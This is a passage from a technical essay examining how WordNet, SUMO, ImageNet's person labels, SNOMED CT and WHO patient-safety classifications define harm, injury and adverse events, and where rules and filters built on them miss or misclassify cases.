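Starting one level higher gives better results. HyperDic's *injure*, an entry in an online dictionary that follows WordNet's structure, lists 18 synsets directly below the bodily sense. They include stabbing, shooting, maiming, torturing and trampling, along with spraining a joint and grazing the skin. The list omits "maul", which WordNet instead links to "injure" by entailment, meaning that one cannot maul somebody without injuring them. A search therefore has to follow both kinds of link.

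Even then, it finds only harm to the body. WordNet's editors grouped verbs by subject, such as body, emotion, communication and social life, and other kinds of harm are in other groups. The table draws on the "injure" entry, HyperDic's entries for *swindle* and *slander*, and DanNet for "oppress".

| Kind of harm | Verbs | Group | Hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | swindle, defraud, scam | Social | cheat, rip off |
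| Reputational | slander, defame, smear | Communication | charge, accuse |
| Societal | oppress, suppress, crush | Social | act, move |
| Emotional | hurt, offend, spite | Emotion | arouse, evoke |

"Steal" is also missing from the branch. Open English Wordnet classes it as a verb of possession and, unlike its definitions of bodily injury, the definition mentions consent: to steal is to take something without the owner's consent.

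Starting the search still higher, to include "oppress" and "offend", also collects harmless acts. The hypernym of "oppress" is "act, move", which covers a great deal of ordinary activity, and the hypernym of "offend" covers calling forth any emotion, including joy. An engineer who wants all the harms has to pick the branches by hand, which requires knowing beforehand which acts are harmful.

Searching the glosses for words such as "injury" and "damage" finds a few more. The gloss of the noun "fraud" mentions injury to another person, and the gloss of "slander" mentions damage to a reputation. But the glosses of "steal", "cheat" and "oppress" contain neither word. As with Cyc's comments, a program that follows only the links never uses this text.

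### Do people agree on the senses?

If a rule refers to a WordNet sense, a person or program also has to decide which sense a sentence uses. This is part of grounding, the step that turns text, records or events into the symbols that rules refer to. "The harm to her knee" could refer to an act, an event or a state. If a rule covers only the state and the grounding step picks the event, the rule will not apply.

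People often disagree about which WordNet sense applies. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers reviewed 363 items. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5 percent of them, and no two agreed on more than 59 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.537, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These items were probably difficult, since they had 7.7 candidate senses on average, compared with 3.57 for WordNet verbs with more than one sense. Merging similar senses reduced the average to 4.2 and removed some of the disagreements. Part of the improvement came from having fewer options, which makes two people more likely to pick the same one by chance. The estimated probability of that rose from 21 to 37 percent.

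*WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) cites an older, more favourable estimate of around 70 percent agreement. The paper also defends WordNet's fine distinctions. When people judge without WordNet whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, their answers tend to match its senses. They agree with one another only about 80 percent of the time even on that simpler task, so the list of senses cannot be the only cause of disagreement.

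Some disagreements about word senses matter more than others for a harm check. Confusing harm as an act with harm as an event may not change the result, because a sensible rule would cover both. But if the check confuses the bodily sense of "injure" with the sense of hurting someone's feelings, it could classify an insult as an assault.

### SUMO's axiom for damaging

SUMO represents damage as a class of processes. SUMO's *Damaging comparison table*, an undated copy of part of the ontology, defines Damaging in English as a process in which an agent brings it about that the patient "no longer functions normally or as intended". "Patient" here is a technical term for whatever the process affects, which may be a person or an object. The copy also has an axiom connecting damage to injury:

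```
(<=>
  (instance ?INJ Injuring)
  (and
    (instance ?INJ Damaging)
    (patient ?INJ Organism)))
```

The symbol `<=>` means "if and only if", and `?INJ` stands for any process. In English, a process is an injuring if and only if it is a damaging that affects an organism. Breaking a leg is both damaging and injuring, while breaking a window is only damaging. Under another axiom, every process has something that brings it about.

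The English definition gives the right answer in some earlier cases because it is about function. A locksmith who drills out a jammed lock does not damage it, because the lock had already stopped working. A doctor who resets a dislocated shoulder doesn't damage it either, since the joint works better afterwards.

It does less well with Betty, whose arm Veronica breaks while pulling her out of the water. The arm no longer functions normally, so breaking it counts as damaging and injuring, even though Betty would otherwise have drowned. This is a reasonable description of what happened to her arm, but a check that treated every injuring as harm would block the rescue.

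Another problem is that spraying weeds counts as injuring under this definition, because weedkiller stops a plant from functioning and a plant is an organism. The definition also leaves out fraud. A swindled pensioner's body still works and the bank transfer functioned as intended, so by this definition nothing was damaged, even if the pensioner lost everything.

A reasoner cannot reach any of these verdicts because the condition about normal function is in the English documentation, not in the axiom. It can infer that an injuring is a damaging and that something caused it, but it cannot infer damage from a description of a broken arm unless someone has already classified the event as damaging.

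The axiom also contains what looks like a mistake. `Organism` is the name of a class, so `(patient ?INJ Organism)` literally makes the class itself the patient, as if someone had injured the concept of an organism. The intended meaning is presumably that the patient is some individual organism:

```
(exists (?X)
  (and
    (instance ?X Organism)
    (patient ?INJ ?X)))
```

With the original wording, a reasoner given the facts that Betty is an organism and that a damaging process affected her still cannot conclude that the process was an injuring. The faulty line need not contradict anything, so a consistency check could easily miss it. A test case that describes a broken arm and queries whether anyone was injured would find the fault quickly.

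SUMO's advantage over WordNet is that people can find and correct this kind of mistake. The axiom is a definite claim about when something is an injury, so anyone can test it on cases. WordNet's link from "harm" to "injure" also looks wrong, but lexicographers could defend it as a rough guide to how people use the two words.

### WordNet's nouns as labels for people

WordNet had a large effect on learned models through ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers used to train and test image-recognition systems. ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet's nouns. For each synset, they collected photographs from search engines and paid online workers to select the ones that matched the gloss. The resulting collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

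A dictionary entry for an insult records that people use the word, but this procedure turned the same entry into an ImageNet category into which workers sorted photographs of real people.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, examined the 2,832 categories below "person". Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged every category they considered potentially unsafe as a label. A category could be offensive in itself, such as a slur, or merely sensitive, meaning it might cause offence if applied inappropriately. The students were told to flag anything doubtful, and they did not rate how bad a label was.

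They flagged 1,593 categories, or 56 percent, which together contained 600,040 images. Many of the flagged categories were not slurs. The sensitive ones included "orphan", "theist" and "Zen Buddhist", which many people would use to describe themselves. The difficulty is in assigning these words to a stranger from a photograph.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the other 1,239 categories were visual. Online workers rated how easily each one brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 categories with obvious answers to exclude careless workers. The median score was 2.60, and only 158 categories reached the threshold of 4. The researchers recommended training image-recognition models on only those 158, less than 6 percent of the original branch.

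| Categories below "person" | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Not flagged, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Not flagged and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The ratings were imperfect. "Daughter" received a 5, although nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is a daughter. The raters were judging how easily they could imagine a daughter, not whether they could identify one in a photograph.

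Yang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 143 of the unflagged categories, with 700 training images for each. Its accuracy was 63.8 percent on the easily pictured categories and 53.0 percent on the others. But it reached 89 percent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. No photographs of such people exist, so the search engines had returned ancient artefacts, the workers had accepted them, and the classifier had learned to recognise old objects instead.

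WordNet's fine distinctions between senses caused trouble here as well. It has two synsets for "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding. The classifier scored only 40 percent on the first, largely because it confused the two, which a person looking at the photographs would also have had difficulty telling apart.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

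A second collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, also took its categories from WordNet's nouns, but its creators collected the images automatically. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found photographs in it labelled with racist and misogynistic slurs. The collection's curators withdrew it after the press reported on a draft of the paper.

The curators did not try to repair the dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that it had 80 million images, which at 32 by 32 pixels were often too small for people to recognise. They could easily have deleted the offensive categories, but nobody could have checked the remaining images by eye.

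WordNet's labels also spread to other collections. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million images, contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that Yang and colleagues had flagged, including "orphan", "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

These cases support the view that a record of how people speak will contain slurs and will not show which uses of a word do harm. WordNet marks some words, such as "gyp", which its gloss describes as sometimes offensive. But these notes are incomplete, and they describe words, whereas the harm in ImageNet came from what people did with the words. "Orphan", for example, needs no warning in a dictionary. Dictionaries also need entries for slurs to explain what they mean, and Open English WordNet has added terms from a resource called Taboo WordNet.

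Because the list was explicit, twelve students could read all 2,832 labels and object to particular ones, which would have been impossible with over a million photographs. But a careful review of the labels came only a decade after ImageNet's creators built the collection.

### Word lists as filters

In 2009, ImageNet's creators tried to remove offensive categories with a word filter that excluded any synset whose gloss described it as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". All 1,593 categories that the students later flagged had passed this filter.

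That number overstates the filter's failure rate, because it includes sensitive words such as "theist", which the filter was never meant to catch. It also counts only what the filter let through, but a list like this can produce false alarms by warning about or blocking something harmless. For example, a program that searched glosses for "offensive" would exclude any American football player whose gloss mentioned the offensive team.

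The "injure" branch shows how both errors arise when a word list is used to check ordinary sentences. The verbs directly below "injure" and "wound" include "pull", "hit", "break" and "turn", since one can pull a muscle or turn an ankle. A filter that flags any sentence containing one of these words would therefore flag "turn the page" and "hit the save button". This problem is general to verbs, as 46 percent of those in WordNet 3.0 have more than one sense.

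WordNet's own example sentences provide a small test of the filter. The synsets for "harm", "tear off", "steal", "cheat", "swindle" and "oppress" have ten in total. Nine describe someone suffering a loss or a wrong, such as a stolen wallet, a lost inheritance or a government oppressing activists, and the filter misses all nine. It flags only the tenth, "These pills won't harm your system", which is a reassurance. The same filter can therefore miss descriptions of harm and flag harmless sentences. The test can't be used to estimate how often such filters fail, because five of the six synsets are outside the branch.

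Adding the missing synsets would fix the nine misses but create more false alarms. "Chisel" is a synonym of "cheat", "crush" of "oppress", and "con" of "swindle", so the filter would also flag a description of a sculptor chiseling, a recipe with crushed garlic and a list of pros and cons.

Matching senses instead of words would remove many of these. Programs have become good at this, and *WiC = TSV = WSD* reports that some had already passed the 70 percent level at which people agree with one another. But "harm" has its usual sense in the sentence about the pills. The word "won't" makes the sentence harmless, and a list of senses does not account for it.

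A learned classifier that reads the whole sentence can take account of "won't", which is one reason developers use such classifiers as guard models for AI systems. But even the whole sentence may not be enough. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated how offensive a swear word was, either alone or in a short dialogue. The ratings depended heavily on the dialogue, and also on the rater's gender and race. A classifier can read the dialogue, but its developers still have to decide whose ratings to train it on.

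## SNOMED CT: injuries and poisonings in description logic

Hospitals avoid some of the ambiguity of English by recording diagnoses as codes. One of the largest sets of such codes is SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology in which Wei and Bodenreider traced the missing link between amputation and excision. When a clinician records a broken shin bone under the code 31978002, software in another hospital or country can find it without interpreting the clinician's wording.

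*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* traces SNOMED CT to a list of pathology terms that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965. SNOMED CT took its present form in 2002, after a merger with another terminology. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) report in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* that the international edition of December 2025 had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names for them and 1.33 million relationships. More than 80 countries use SNOMED CT, mostly for patient records but increasingly for disease registries and software that advises clinicians.

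It covers a much narrower subject than Cyc and uses a much weaker logic. In exchange, its reasoner always finishes.

### Defining a broken shin bone

A SNOMED CT definition combines broader concepts with attributes, which are relations to other concepts. The two most common attributes of disorders are *finding site*, which gives the part of the body, and *associated morphology*, which gives the change in its tissue. A definition of a fracture of the tibia, or shin bone, can start from these:

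- `∃findingSite.BoneStructureOfTibia` covers anything wrong with the tibia, including tumours and infections.
- `∃associatedMorphology.Fracture` covers any broken bone.
- Joining the two with "and" leaves the fractures of the tibia.

The full definition, which Rodrigues, Schulz and Rector, in *Scrutinizing the axiomatic basis of SNOMED CT*, reproduce, also names two broader concepts and puts the attributes into a role group:

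```
FractureOfTibia ≡ InjuryOfTibia ⊓ FractureOfLowerLeg
   ⊓ ∃roleGroup.( ∃findingSite.BoneStructureOfTibia
                ⊓ ∃associatedMorphology.Fracture )
```

The role group keeps each site together with its own morphology. Without groups, the definition of a single concept for a broken tibia with a burned hand would list two sites and two morphologies, and the reasoner could combine "tibia" with "burn" and infer a burned tibia. Ceusters and Pengput explain in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders* that SNOMED CT's developers introduced role groups to prevent such misclassifications.

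The symbol `≡` means that anything meeting these conditions is a fracture of the tibia. Only 36.5 percent of the concepts in the November 2022 release had a definition like this. The rest were primitive, meaning that their conditions hold for every case but are not enough to identify one. A reasoner can infer which broader concepts a primitive concept belongs under, but it cannot infer that another concept belongs under the primitive one unless an editor has placed it there. If "drug poisoning" were primitive, a new code for poisoning by a new drug would be outside it until somebody added the link.

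### Poisonings and adverse drug reactions

SNOMED CT has several attributes for causes. *Causative agent*, which appears in about 19 percent of disorders, names an organism, a substance or a physical force. *Due to* links a disorder to another condition or to a procedure, and *associated with* records a connection without specifying whether it is causal.

One of the codes in *Smart Forms*, a specification for electronic health forms, stands for "Adverse reaction caused by lovastatin", a drug that lowers cholesterol. In simplified form, its definition could be:

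`AdverseReactionToLovastatin ≡ AdverseReaction ⊓ ∃causativeAgent.Lovastatin`

Suppose the terminology also records that lovastatin is a statin, and defines an adverse reaction to a statin in the same way. The reasoner then places the lovastatin reaction under the statin reaction, so a search for adverse reactions to any statin will find this patient. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification* gives an example of another kind of axiom, for chemical variants. If a product's active ingredient is a modification of a substance, the product also has that substance as an active ingredient. A warning about a drug can therefore cover the drug's salts without listing them.

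To define a poisoning by lovastatin, we would replace `AdverseReaction` with `Poisoning` and leave the rest unchanged. The simplified definitions omit the dose, anyone's intentions and how the patient would have been without the drug, so the clinician has to judge these when choosing between the two codes. More detailed definitions could express some of these distinctions as attributes, but they eventually rely on concepts that have only a name. Ceusters and Pengput note that none of the concepts at the top of SNOMED CT's main hierarchies has a formal definition.

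The causative agent can also be something other than the substance that set off the reaction. Rodrigues and colleagues composed a definition for an allergic disease of the small intestine from two existing SNOMED CT concepts. Its causative agent is immunoglobulin E, an antibody that the patient's own body makes, and the definition does not include the food or drug that set off the allergy. A rule that patients should avoid the causative agent of their last reaction would therefore apply to the antibody instead of the food or drug.

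### A logic without "not"

SNOMED CT uses a description logic from the EL family. Its definitions of disorders need only four constructions: "is a kind of", "is the same as", "and", and "has some". According to *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*, SNOMED CT's designers deliberately chose a simple logic that guarantees efficient computation. A reasoner for EL keeps adding consequences until nothing new follows. If definitions could also contain "or", the reasoner might have to consider each option separately, and twenty independent two-way choices give more than a million combinations. In 2010, Wei and Bodenreider classified all of SNOMED CT in about 17 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

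To keep this speed, the logic does not allow "not" in a definition. SNOMED CT defines being born without a left arm by giving the left arm as the finding site and agenesis, meaning that the body part never developed, as the morphology. People understand the combination, but in the logic a finding site is something that exists. A rule that told nurses to check the circulation in any limb with a disorder would therefore apply to the missing arm.

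For findings that a clinician has ruled out or only suspects, SNOMED CT has a separate branch of "situations". A situation links to a finding and gives its context, such as known present, known absent or suspected. To the reasoner, "known absent" is simply another value, and this can turn the hierarchy upside down. Here are two simplified definitions:

```
NoPenicillinAllergy ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃finding.PenicillinAllergy
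                                ⊓ ∃context.KnownAbsent
NoDrugAllergy       ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃finding.DrugAllergy
                                ⊓ ∃context.KnownAbsent
```

A penicillin allergy is a drug allergy, so anything that meets the first definition also meets the second. The reasoner therefore wrongly infers that a patient with no penicillin allergy has no drug allergy, when only the reverse inference is valid. If a program skipped the allergy check for everyone under `NoDrugAllergy`, it could approve a sulfa drug for a patient dangerously allergic to it. Suspected findings don't have this problem, since a suspected penicillin allergy is a suspected drug allergy.

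### Missing links and wrong links

In 2011, Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider audited the part of SNOMED CT that hospitals use most, a subset of about 6,300 concepts for patients' problem lists. They checked whether the hierarchy placed these concepts sensibly for two practical applications. When something looked wrong, they traced it to its source, changed the source in their own copy and reran the reasoner to confirm that the change worked.

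They found serious problems with some of the most common diagnoses. Myocardial infarction (heart attack) was not classified under ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Because of this missing link, a correct safety rule against giving a certain drug to patients with ischaemic heart disease would give no warning for a patient whose record contained only the code for a heart attack.

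Wrong links in the hierarchy cause false alarms. The hierarchy classed diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there, and placed the foot in the pelvis and the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. A rule about abdominal injuries could therefore apply to a cut on the foot. Rector and colleagues listed anatomical branches among the areas that needed reworking. The arteries of the foot are distant branches of arteries in the abdomen, so if editors treat a branch as part of the vessel it comes from, the reasoner will place the foot's arteries in the abdomen too.

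If a rule has an exception, a wrong link can cause a missed warning instead of a false alarm. For example, a rule might require a scan after a fall "unless the patient has a disorder of the abdomen". If diabetes were wrongly classified as a disorder of the abdomen, every diabetic would be exempt from the scan.

Anatomy is difficult for SNOMED CT because it represents body parts with three concepts each. For the hand, these are "entire hand", "part of hand", and "hand structure", which covers the other two. SNOMED International's *Anatomical concept model* explains that the "entire" concept represents the real body part. Because a finger is a hand structure, the reasoner can infer that a finger injury is a hand injury. The definition of an amputation, however, has to refer to the entire limb. If an editor links it to the limb structure by mistake, the reasoner will classify a finger amputation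 as a kind of arm amputation.

The right placement sometimes depends on what a word means. *What is the abdomen?* compares definitions from several anatomical references. Some give "abdominopelvic region" or "abdominopelvis" as a synonym of "abdomen", while another lists the pelvis separately. Clinicians also use "intra-abdominal abscess" for pus in either the abdominal or the pelvic cavity. Whether a rule about abdominal injuries should cover a bladder injury depends on which meaning its author intended, and the reasoner can't determine that.

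### Duplicates and incomplete definitions

The second error that Wei and Bodenreider investigated was a duplicate. SNOMED CT had a concept called "white blood cell sample" and, below it, another called "leukocyte specimen", although a leukocyte is a white blood cell. The reasoner missed the duplicate because "leukocyte specimen" was primitive, meaning not fully defined, and detected it once Wei and Bodenreider completed the definition. If one poisoning had two such codes, a rule written for the lower code would miss every patient recorded under the upper one.

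Rodrigues and colleagues looked for incomplete definitions by comparing SNOMED CT with a draft of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They matched diseases of the circulatory and digestive systems to SNOMED CT concepts by name, combining several concepts where necessary. They then compared ICD-11's written definition of each disease with SNOMED CT's formal one.

| | Circulatory | Digestive |
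|---|---|---|
| Diseases matched by name | 364 | 424 |
| Formal definition did not express the full meaning | 138 (38%) | 150 (35%) |

The missing part was often an adjective or a qualifier. The definition of "constrictive pericarditis" did not represent "constrictive", and that of "hypertensive crisis" did not represent "crisis". The second omission could prevent a safety rule from distinguishing an emergency from a chronic condition. The rule can refer to the code for hypertensive crisis directly, but a query for all crises cannot be relied on to return it.

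These percentages are not error rates for SNOMED CT as a whole. Two master's students did the matching, one for each chapter, under the same senior expert. ICD-11 was unfinished at the time, and the comparison did not check whether ICD-11's definitions were medically sound. Most of the mismatched concepts were primitive, meaning that their definitions in SNOMED CT were not marked as complete.

Lee and colleagues describe a concept in the Canadian edition for a CT scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine with contrast, a substance that makes tissues easier to see and that some patients are allergic to. The contrast appears in only one of the definition's four role groups. One of the concept's parents is a scan concept that doesn't specify contrast, even though a more specific parent with contrast exists. A rule that looked for contrast anywhere in the definition would find this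 scan, but a rule written for the more specific parent would miss it.

One of the three researchers audited 58 of these Canadian scan concepts and found a possible problem in 38. The problems were inconsistencies and omissions rather than outright false statements, but an omission can stop a rule from applying just as easily as a false statement can.

### Four patients instead of 4,616

These audits show that errors exist, but not how many patients they affect. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured this on the records of about 7 million people from American hospitals and clinics. They collected 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones, all confirmed by experts and still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. For each error, they searched for patients with the broader condition and calculated how the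 result would change if the error were corrected.

| Search | Error | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial injury of the pelvic region | Leaves out abrasions | 4 | 4,616 |
| Arthritis of the knee | Leaves out osteoarthritis | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Traumatic blister | Leaves out infected blisters of the trunk | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Toxic metabolic encephalopathy | Includes metabolic encephalopathy | 192,904 | 68,056 |
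| Closed wound of the head | Includes closed injury of the head | 201,061 | 193,926 |

The fourth row concerns poisoning. Encephalopathy is disturbed brain function. The metabolic kind comes from the body's own chemistry, as in liver failure, and the toxic kind from a drug or poison. One wrong link caused a search for toxic metabolic encephalopathy to include patients on the basis of a metabolic diagnosis, and they made up nearly two-thirds of the results.

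SNOMED CT also placed toxic encephalopathy under toxic metabolic encephalopathy, while the experts wanted the reverse. Correcting one error can make a search worse until the other is corrected too. If an editor reversed only this link, a search for toxic encephalopathy would also return all the patients with metabolic encephalopathy.

As the blister example shows, many errors hardly matter. Searches for very broad conditions also changed little, because they already found so many patients by other routes. Hao and colleagues report that the errors had a statistically significant effect, but this is a weak result, since a missing link can never increase the share of relevant patients a search finds. The individual figures are more useful because they show which errors to fix first.

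There are probably many more such errors. In one earlier audit, a program proposed 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. If the sample was representative, that program alone found about 2,900 missing links.

### How well do corrections work?

SNOMED CT's editors do fix errors. Hao and colleagues started with 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in editions from 2015 to 2022, but dropped 368 (45 percent) because the September 2023 edition included them. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* describes an audit of the 2004 edition in which SNOMED CT's scientific director confirmed all the reported errors and corrected them in later releases. Routine revision continues, and SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT February 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports edits to about 131 concepts for procedures that burn or seal tissue.

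The description logic makes errors easier to repair. Rector and colleagues found that most of the problems were systematic, and that fixing the root cause of one would usually fix similar errors elsewhere. Their audit took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team could check the whole problem-list subset thoroughly in under two years. Without formal definitions, the same mistakes might have stayed hidden in many separate programs.

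When editors correct SNOMED CT by retiring a concept, existing records keep the old code. Lee and colleagues report that SNOMED CT had retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous by December 2025. A duplicate has an obvious replacement, but an ambiguous code may have none, because nobody can tell which meaning the clinician intended. A safety rule that uses only current codes would miss a diagnosis recorded under a retired one.

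SNOMED CT also does its intended job well. Ceusters and Pengput, who criticize its foundations, write that studies over 20 years have generally found its coverage excellent for its purpose, and that it performs very well in searches for groups of patients. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the hierarchy to define such groups, but warns that the hierarchy's author may have a different idea of a condition than the researcher. For example, gestational diabetes may or may not belong in a study of diabetes. The conference overview *SNOMED CT* reports that an early project used the terminology's logical structure to improve the grouping of terms for adverse drug reactions.

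A researcher can usually tolerate a search that misses a few percent of patients, and can look through the results for obvious mistakes. But an automatic prescription check has to be right for each patient, and nobody notices when it fails to give a warning.

### Coverage and human coders

Fung, McDonald and Srinivasan (2010), in *The UMLS-CORE project*, compared the terms that large healthcare institutions used in their problem lists. They found most of the frequent terms in standard terminologies, but fewer of the rare ones. On average, two institutions' lists shared only 21 percent of their terms. Clinicians used the shared concepts about eight times as often as those that appeared at only one institution. A safety rule tested at one hospital may therefore work elsewhere for common conditions but fail for unusual ones.

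A SNOMED CT concept doesn't help if the record uses a different code or none. Clinicians sometimes record a cancer with a code for abnormal tissue that is meant for laboratory reports, and a search for disorders will then miss the cancer. Much of what clinicians know about a patient appears only in free text, such as discharge summaries, which someone has to code before a rule can use it.

In a public benchmark for this task, six clinicians labelled 272 discharge summaries from an American hospital. Songsiritat (2026), in *SNO-PI*, reports an average agreement of 0.85 between pairs of clinicians, measured as the overlap between their labels divided by everything either of them labelled. This is high for such detailed work, and much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from personal habits. For example, the abbreviation "pcp" is labelled at every occurrence in 32 summaries and at none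 in 38 others.

Habits like this could matter for safety. Songsiritat illustrates the problem with an invented note that lists several allergies, only one of which is coded. A program that reads only the codes cannot determine whether the patient tolerates the other drugs or has allergies to them that nobody coded.

The 272 summaries contain 75,463 labels but only 6,595 different concepts, about 3 percent of the roughly 219,000 SNOMED CT concepts that coders could have used. A program trained on these summaries will therefore often encounter conditions that had no example in its training data.

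### Language models as coders

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the same kind of summaries. When the models had no list of candidates to choose from, 11 to 19 percent of the codes they produced did not exist in the US edition. Some of these were retired or came from other countries' editions, and others were invented.

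The researchers then had software retrieve five candidate concepts for each medical phrase and told the model to choose among them. This removed almost all the nonexistent codes, leaving none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model. But the models recovered only 23 to 25 percent of the reference labels, down from 32 to 55 percent when they identified phrases and chose codes on their own. The right concept may often have been missing from the list, because the retrieval model was small and supplied only five candidates per phrase. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with a better search tool.

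In another version, the models received the exact phrases to code. Even among the codes that existed, only 35 to 52 percent matched the reference. These accuracy figures call for some caution because most of the researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to add labels to the reference set. They acknowledge that this favours the product. The count of nonexistent codes does not depend on those labels. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study.

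Specialised systems do better but are still well below human agreement. On the public benchmark in October 2026, Songsiritat's system came first with a score of 0.54. The score is the amount of text that both the system and the human coders linked to a concept, divided by the amount that either linked to it, averaged over all concepts. The organisers treat the clinicians' agreement of 0.85 as the upper limit. Some of the gap is harmless, because near misses get no credit. A system that picks "kidney stone" where the coder chose "staghorn stone", a kind of kidney stone, scores the same as if it had picked an unrelated disease.

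Before training on any labelled summaries, one of the system's models was trained to match SNOMED CT's synonyms to the right concepts, with similar concepts from the hierarchy as wrong answers. After this training, it chose the right concept from ten candidates for 85 percent of phrases whose concepts appear in the labelled training summaries, and for 71 percent of the others. SNOMED CT's hand-written names and links partly made up for the missing labelled examples.

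Learned models can also help audit the terminology. One of the studies behind Hao and colleagues' list used a neural network that compared concepts' names, definitions and places in the hierarchy. Two experts confirmed 216 of the missing links it proposed. The experts were still needed because a plausible link between two names can be medically wrong.

A program can check exactly whether a code in a model's output exists and whether SNOMED CT has retired it. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* presents a tool that checks definitions users compose from several concepts. It looks for nine kinds of error, such as an attribute that does not belong with a certain type of concept. All these checks would accept a valid code for the wrong disease.

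Under the benchmark's rules, coders link a finding to the plain concept even if the note rules it out or it belongs to the patient's family history, so "no sign of poisoning" gets the code for poisoning. That is reasonable for testing whether a system recognises medical terms, but before a safety rule could use the codes, another program would have to reread the note and work out which conditions the patient has.

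## Patient-safety classifications: defining an adverse event

SNOMED CT has codes for adverse reactions, but clinicians must judge what counts as one. Patient-safety researchers have tried to write down criteria for that judgment so that hospitals can count harmful events and compare their counts. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018) put the number of incident reports from England and Wales at about 100,000 a month in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*. That is too many for anyone to investigate one by one, and the people or software sorting them need a definition of harm.

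*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) cites a survey that found 14 definitions of "adverse event" and 17 of "error".

### Four definitions and three patients

The World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a common vocabulary in its *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009). The table compares the framework's definition of an adverse event with three others. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* gives the definition for the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which reviewers search patient records for warning signs. Mayor, Baines and colleagues (2017) used the second definition in *Measuring harm and informing quality improvement in the Welsh NHS*. *Definition of adverse events and reactions according to EU clinical trial directive* gives the third, which comes from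 a 2001 European Union directive.

| Source | What counts as an adverse event |
|---|---|
| WHO framework | An incident that results in harm to a patient |
| Global Trigger Tool | An unintended physical injury that medical care causes or contributes to, and that leads to extra monitoring, treatment, a hospital stay or death |
| Welsh study | An injury related to medical management, including failure to diagnose or treat, as opposed to a complication of the disease |
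| EU directive | Any untoward medical occurrence in someone who has received a medicinal product, whether or not the product caused it |

If someone in a drug trial slips on ice and breaks a wrist, the injury is an adverse event under the EU directive. It isn't one under the other three definitions, because medical care had nothing to do with it. The directive's breadth makes sense for a trial, which has to collect events before anyone knows which ones the drug caused.

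The Welsh definition explicitly includes cases where a doctor overlooks a tumour and the patient gets worse. The Global Trigger Tool's wording is unclear on such cases, because someone has to decide whether care that never took place "contributed to" an injury.

In the third case, from Cooper and colleagues, a doctor prescribed amoxicillin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy. Someone corrected the error and the patient received a different antibiotic, but the patient reported losing trust in doctors and being extremely anxious about taking the new drug. Cooper and colleagues class this as moderate harm. It is not an adverse event under the Global Trigger Tool's definition because there was no physical injury. WHO's framework gives no clear answer. It lists suffering, including fear, as a kind of harm, but it defines harm as impairment of the body's structure or function "and/or any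 deleterious effect arising there from", and the patient's anxiety did not arise from any impairment.

The narrower definition is also more widely used in research. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* reviews studies covering 552,623 records, and 75 percent of those studies used the Global Trigger Tool, which uses the narrower definition.

Researchers can also share a definition but apply it differently. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* describes six studies in which reviewers scored, from 1 to 6, how likely it was that medical care had caused an event. Two of the studies counted any score of 2 or more as an adverse event, while the other four required at least 4, so an event scored 3 counted only in the first two. Such differences probably explain part of the variation in published rates, which run from 7 to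 40 percent of patients.

### How WHO's labels depend on the outcome

In WHO's framework, an incident is an event or circumstance that could have caused, or did cause, unnecessary harm to a patient. Runciman and colleagues illustrate the main types with an example in which a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. The mistake is the same in each case, and the type of incident depends on what happens next. If the nurse notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient reacts and dies, it is an adverse event.

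The word "unnecessary" keeps ordinary surgery from counting as an incident. An incision to open the abdomen is harm under WHO's definition, but it is necessary harm, so it is not an incident. Deciding that an incision was necessary means comparing it with the alternatives, which requires the same choice of baseline as the counterfactual account of harm. The framework does not specify how to make this comparison.

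A later outcome can change how an incident is classified. WHO describes a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who slips at night on the way to the bathroom. If the patient is unhurt, the incident type is "patient accident – fall". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the incident type is likely to be "clinical management", with the fall as a contributing factor.

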